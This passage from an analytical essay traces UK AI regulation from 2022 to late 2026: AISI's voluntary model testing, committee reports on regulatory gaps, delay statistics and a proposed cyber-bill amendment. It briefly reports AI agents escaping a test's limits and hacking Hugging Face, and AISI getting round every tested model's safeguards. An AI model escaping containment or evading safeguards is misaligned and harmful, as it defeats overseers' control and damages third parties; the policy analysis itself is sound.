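The organisers replied that the narrow focus was deliberate. Tech Monitor reported that the department considered frontier risks severe enough to justify it, and that other events would surround the summit. Clifford said the roughly 100 guests he then expected would include representatives of international civil society. After the summit, he told MPs that he counted bias as a safety risk and rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers. The British chair recorded that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same urgency as frontier risks.

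The organisers did invite a few critics from civil society. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned ministers and company executives that a few firms were becoming still more dominant. But these few invitations fell well short of the equal role that the letter's signatories had asked for.

A complaint that was harder to answer was that the government had failed to regulate. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, one academic argued that researchers already understood many current harms and had developed ways to address them, so frontier AI was no excuse for inaction. Sunak's main argument against legislation was that nobody understood the technology well enough. That may apply to a model that does not yet exist, but it is much less convincing for software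 that sorts job applications. The organisers were willing to discuss current harms but offered no new legal protection from them.

### How far this broke with the 2022 approach

In 2022, DCMS had proposed to regulate uses of AI and asked regulators not to impose controls on "low or hypothetical" risks. The Taskforce, by contrast, examined models before anyone knew all their uses, looking for dangers that might never appear.

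| | Sector regulators | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | A product or decision in their field | A general-purpose model |
| When they can act | Mostly once AI has a particular use | Before and after release |
| What they look for | Breaches of existing law | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| What they can compel | Whatever existing law allows | Nothing |

Testing models addressed a weakness in the earlier plan, which left the developers of general-purpose models largely beyond the sector regulators' reach. AISI could report a fault directly to the developer, who could correct it for every product built on the model. AISI could also look for abilities that fell outside every regulator's remit. But testing a model alone could show little about whether a bank or hospital would use it properly, so the sector regulators were still needed.

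The government had already promised in its white paper to monitor unlikely risks, so its attitude to them changed less abruptly than a comparison with 2022 suggests. The Taskforce turned that promise into a research programme with staff and access to models.

The government's policy on legislation hardly changed. After the June speech, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) described a continuing move from putting innovation first towards greater regulation. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but by October Sunak was defending the old position. City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* quoted him as saying that encouraging innovation had "historically" been the right approach for Britain. His argument that laws might not suit a poorly understood technology was close to the one Philp had made in 2021. The government had changed what it examined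 and took extreme risks more seriously, but it still preferred voluntary measures. As a result, the body responsible for the most severe risks had fewer legal powers than an ordinary sector regulator.

### The February 2024 response

The government brought the two kinds of oversight together on 6 February 2024, when Donelan published its delayed response to the white paper consultation. Sector regulators would continue to apply the five principles without a statutory duty to do so, though ministers kept under review whether to introduce one. The government asked several regulators to publish their AI plans by 30 April and offered £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools. This was the first money dedicated to a problem that DCMS had acknowledged in 2022, but it was well below what the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for.

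AISI had a more secure budget. In November, the government had promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. This was separate from the "over £100 million" ministers advertised in February, most of which was for nine AI research hubs. The department's AI policy and safety staff, including AISI's, had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year. The institute had also started testing models.

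Most importantly, ministers now accepted in the response that regulating by use might "miss significant risks" from the most capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. They gave the example of an imaginary accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The model has learned from biased employment records, and the tool unfairly rejects a candidate. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, even though the model's developer was in a better position to prevent the discrimination. Less than a year earlier, ministers had thought it too soon to decide such questions of liability.

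Ministers therefore made a case for binding duties on the few companies developing highly capable general-purpose models. They suggested choosing which models to cover based on both the computing power used in training and tests of ability in risky areas, and changing the thresholds as the technology developed. The duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting corporate governance standards. Ministers expected every country to need legislation eventually, but set no date for a British law.

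They also set conditions for legislating. The government would first have to conclude that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, and that it could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively. It would also have to find targeted rules that would greatly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition.

These conditions guard against a hasty law, but they are hard to meet together, and the government needed information from the companies to judge whether some of them had been met. AISI was supposed to supply much of the evidence about whether models were dangerous, yet it could examine only what developers agreed to show it. If a developer had openly refused, ministers would at least have known that the voluntary system was failing. It would have been harder to detect a developer that cooperated but gave testers too little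 time or access, and ministers might have taken the lack of alarming results as a reason to wait.

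## Whether the light-touch model held up

In early December 2026, Britain still had no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator, so the light-touch model had formally survived. Its success depended on existing regulators being able to apply the principles, AI companies letting AISI test their models, and later governments keeping to the policy so that businesses could plan around it. Ministers had also promised economic benefits. The model did worst on regulators' ability to apply the principles and on political stability. Voluntary testing achieved a good deal but left serious gaps, and the economic evidence is too weak to show much either way.

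### What the regulators managed to do

The regulators published their AI plans in spring 2024, as ministers had asked in the February response. Most of the plans described existing powers and projects. The Financial Conduct Authority matched its rulebook to the five principles. For accountability, it pointed to the rules that make named senior managers answerable for their part of a business. The medicines regulator intended to move many AI products into higher risk classes, which require an independent body to assess a device before it goes on sale. The equality commission picked a few priorities, including recruitment and police use of facial recognition, and warned that its budget limited what it could take on.

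The plans are some evidence for the government's view that regulators would respond to non-binding principles. But the regulators with the firmest plans were those that already had strong powers and a well-defined industry to supervise, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's lawyers had predicted in 2023. The plans also could not help in areas such as recruitment, where no regulator had overall charge.

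Parliamentary committees doubted the light-touch model from early on. In August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's legislative programme because it feared that other countries' rules would otherwise become the standard. Ministers declined to introduce one.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more sympathetic to the government and broadly accepted its approach, but nearly a year after the white paper it still thought the arrangements for carrying it out were not ready. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the peers wanted Britain to "regulate proportionately" and chart its own course. They also asked for faster funding of the central support teams, powers for some regulators to investigate and punish, and a legal review of liability. They were most impatient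 about copyright, writing in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government could not "sit on its hands" for a decade and hope the courts would provide an answer.

In May 2024 the Commons science committee concluded that the £10 million ministers had offered regulators in February was too little for the task, according to its press release on Wired-Gov. The committee considered the sum small even compared with what the leading AI developers earned in the UK alone.

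The most thorough assessment came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators could tackle some harms from AI, but no single body coordinated them, and gaps between them left people without redress. DCMS had similarly called the existing law a patchwork in 2022.

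Most of the committee's examples were uses of AI already under way, such as profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. Ministers had conceded much of this in February 2024, in their hypothetical example of an accountancy firm, but had not changed the law.

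The Joint Committee on Human Rights also listed regulators' funding and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections. In a Commons debate in December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators can audit a service provided by people but have no equivalent way to enforce rules on advice from an AI tool (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He overstated the point, since the Financial Conduct Authority can act against an authorised firm whatever software it uses. But his description is fair for a general-purpose chatbot that gives financial or medical advice without belonging to any regulated firm.

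The human rights committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the rules would cover the entire AI supply chain, including developers.

Supporters of the existing model can reply that the committee collected examples of harm but did not measure how common such harm is. A new regulator would also compete with the existing ones for scarce specialists and could take years to set up. These are good reasons to doubt that a new body would quickly do better, but they do little to defend the government's record on coordination. Ministers had promised to provide it themselves, and the committee could not find it after more than three years.

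### Testing by consent

AISI had trouble getting access to models at first. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in May 2024 the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. MPs regarded this as a breach of the Bletchley agreement and asked the next government to name the companies responsible. A breach was hard to prove because the text the companies had accepted at Bletchley committed them to testing in general, not to testing any particular model. Naming a company would still have been a useful penalty, because the system had no others.

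Access improved in late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published the results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and had found a way round the safeguards of every system it examined, although some had become much harder to break. On 12 October 2026, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

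This record is better than the lack of legal powers would suggest. Companies had reasons to cooperate, since AISI employed skilled researchers and could draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that the companies lacked. Companies also benefited from learning of flaws before release, when they could fix them quietly.

A different weakness emerged in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The agents did the damage during the developer's own testing, so inspecting the finished product shortly before release would have come too late. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting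 requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it in AI. Her complaint concerned ARIA and included no claim that anyone had influenced AISI's tests. But a voluntary system relies heavily on trust between officials and a few companies, and the Lords had warned in 2024 about developers capturing the people meant to regulate them.

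A second Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up the subject in October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

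Five weeks later, on 18 November, they published their conclusions in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and Britain as a global leader in AI security research. They also wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. They identified ten gaps:

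- Acceptable risk: the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Access: AISI has no statutory power to obtain a model.
- Verification: nobody independently checks companies' claims about safety.
- Internal use: controls on how developers train, contain and use models before release are insufficient.
- Evidence before release: a developer need not show that a model is safe.
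- Incidents: companies have no general duty to report them.
- Power to stop: the government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model.
- Irreversible release: safeguards are too weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a developer can hardly recall.
- Liability and redress: people harmed by AI have inadequate remedies.
- Whistleblowers: employees who report dangers need better protection.

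Giving AISI a right of access would fill only one of these gaps. A company could still release a model even if testers found a serious danger. In October, Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but the minister had no general power to enforce this.

The best defence of voluntary testing is that British law might not achieve much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A developer compelled by law might also hand over only what the statute required, while a willing one may share more. This argument is strong for open-weight models from abroad but weaker for companies that sell to British customers or employ researchers in London, as Google DeepMind does, because Parliament could make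 reporting and testing a condition of doing business. A law could also set minimum duties and leave companies free to cooperate further.

### What the economic figures can show

Ministers had argued since 2021 that lighter regulation would help AI businesses and speed up adoption. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, provides the most relevant evidence. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41), a difference of about 15 releases over eight years.

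Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which ranked first at the time, though European software developers could build products with it immediately.

The causes of the delays suggest that the UK's advantage over the EU did not come from light-touch regulation. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, but mainly to data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. That law is broadly similar in the UK and the EU, and is binding in both. The paper suggests that the EU did worse because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

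The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, after the study ended. The comparison therefore cannot show what Britain gained by refusing to pass a similar law. It gives modest support to a narrower claim from the 2022 policy paper, that companies benefit when an existing regulator explains clearly how old law applies to AI.

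Even the narrower claim should be treated with some caution. The authors inferred each company's reasons from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulation for a product that was not ready. Meta also affects the averages, because it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The problem may be fading too, as no company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market in the first five months of 2026. US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and a restricted one, Mythos. Lighter British regulation could not have prevented these withdrawals, which the authors cited in suggesting that American national security policy might now be the greater obstacle.

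Investment figures show even less about regulation. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the UK, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (Roupakia, 2026). That 63-fold gap is much larger than the roughly eightfold difference between the two economies, but regulation is an unlikely explanation because the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law either. The gap probably has more to do with American capital markets and the location of the largest technology companies. A proper test would compare investment in Britain before and after 2022 with the trend in similar countries that regulated differently, and would have to separate the effect of the policy from that of the worldwide boom that followed ChatGPT.

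MPs on the business committee countered the government's economic argument by suggesting that better safety rules could increase growth. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, but argued that businesses and the public would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it. This is plausible, particularly after a summer of alarming incidents, but the OECD estimates cover the benefits of using AI, not the effect of regulation on its use.

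### Labour's promise and its postponement

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Donelan had described a similar approach in February, but with conditions. The new government made a vaguer commitment in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not include an AI bill.

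Growth soon took priority. In January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent Onwurah the final version of the international scientific report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. Kyle (2025) opened the covering letter with the government's new "blueprint to accelerate growth" and presented safety as something the government was building on.

When he renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February, he also narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Under the 2023 plan, effects on society, including biased outputs, had been one of its four areas of testing. The change left bias more firmly with the sector regulators, whose weaknesses the human rights committee later described.

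The promised bill did not appear. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed this to fear of impeding growth, with Europe seen as a warning.

Ministers could argue that waiting had saved them from a bad law, because the 2024 plans concerned models that companies train and then release, and a statute based closely on them might have missed agents that cause harm during internal tests. But a duty to report serious incidents would have been useful whatever form the technology took.

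The delay also undermined the certainty that a light-touch policy was supposed to give businesses. From 2024, both main parties said that binding rules for frontier developers would eventually be needed, but neither said when. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* urged ministers to set a clear timetable for any later bill, to give developers certainty and maintain public trust.

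Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, already a junior AI minister, a place at Cabinet meetings. The new government spoke more forcefully about AI, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that it was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

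### The amendment to the cyber bill

The government first moved towards compulsion in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not primarily about AI. Ministers had introduced it to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and the digital companies that supply them. The bill would require regulated organisations to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

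Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would add AI products to its definition of a digital service. They wanted to find out whether ministers thought the definition included language models and agents.

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, meaning rules they make under powers granted by an Act.

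Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing the change. She wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer might count as a critical supplier under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers so late in the bill's passage. She also feared that regulation would slow British access to foreign models, and cited GovAI's 7% figure as evidence that it already did.

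The two accounts are compatible, since a power to investigate incidents may be drafted broadly enough to cover developers. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, because Parliament would be granting the powers before ministers had decided how to use them. Her argument from the GovAI figure is weaker, because the study attributed the problem mostly to data protection law.

If Smith read the clause correctly, testing would no longer depend on consent, because a developer that refused to cooperate could face a penalty. The clause could also help close the gaps in access and incident reporting that MPs identified in November. However, the powers would depend on a link to cybersecurity and essential services. They would do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased system, and might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service used.

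The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

Burnham set out his wider policy on 30 November, calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Twelve days earlier, MPs had found gaps in Britain's own arrangements, including in disclosure and independent checks. They also wanted an international convention, but alongside domestic legislation, and warned that neither would be enough alone. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so the bill's timing would depend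 partly on negotiations with the United States and China.
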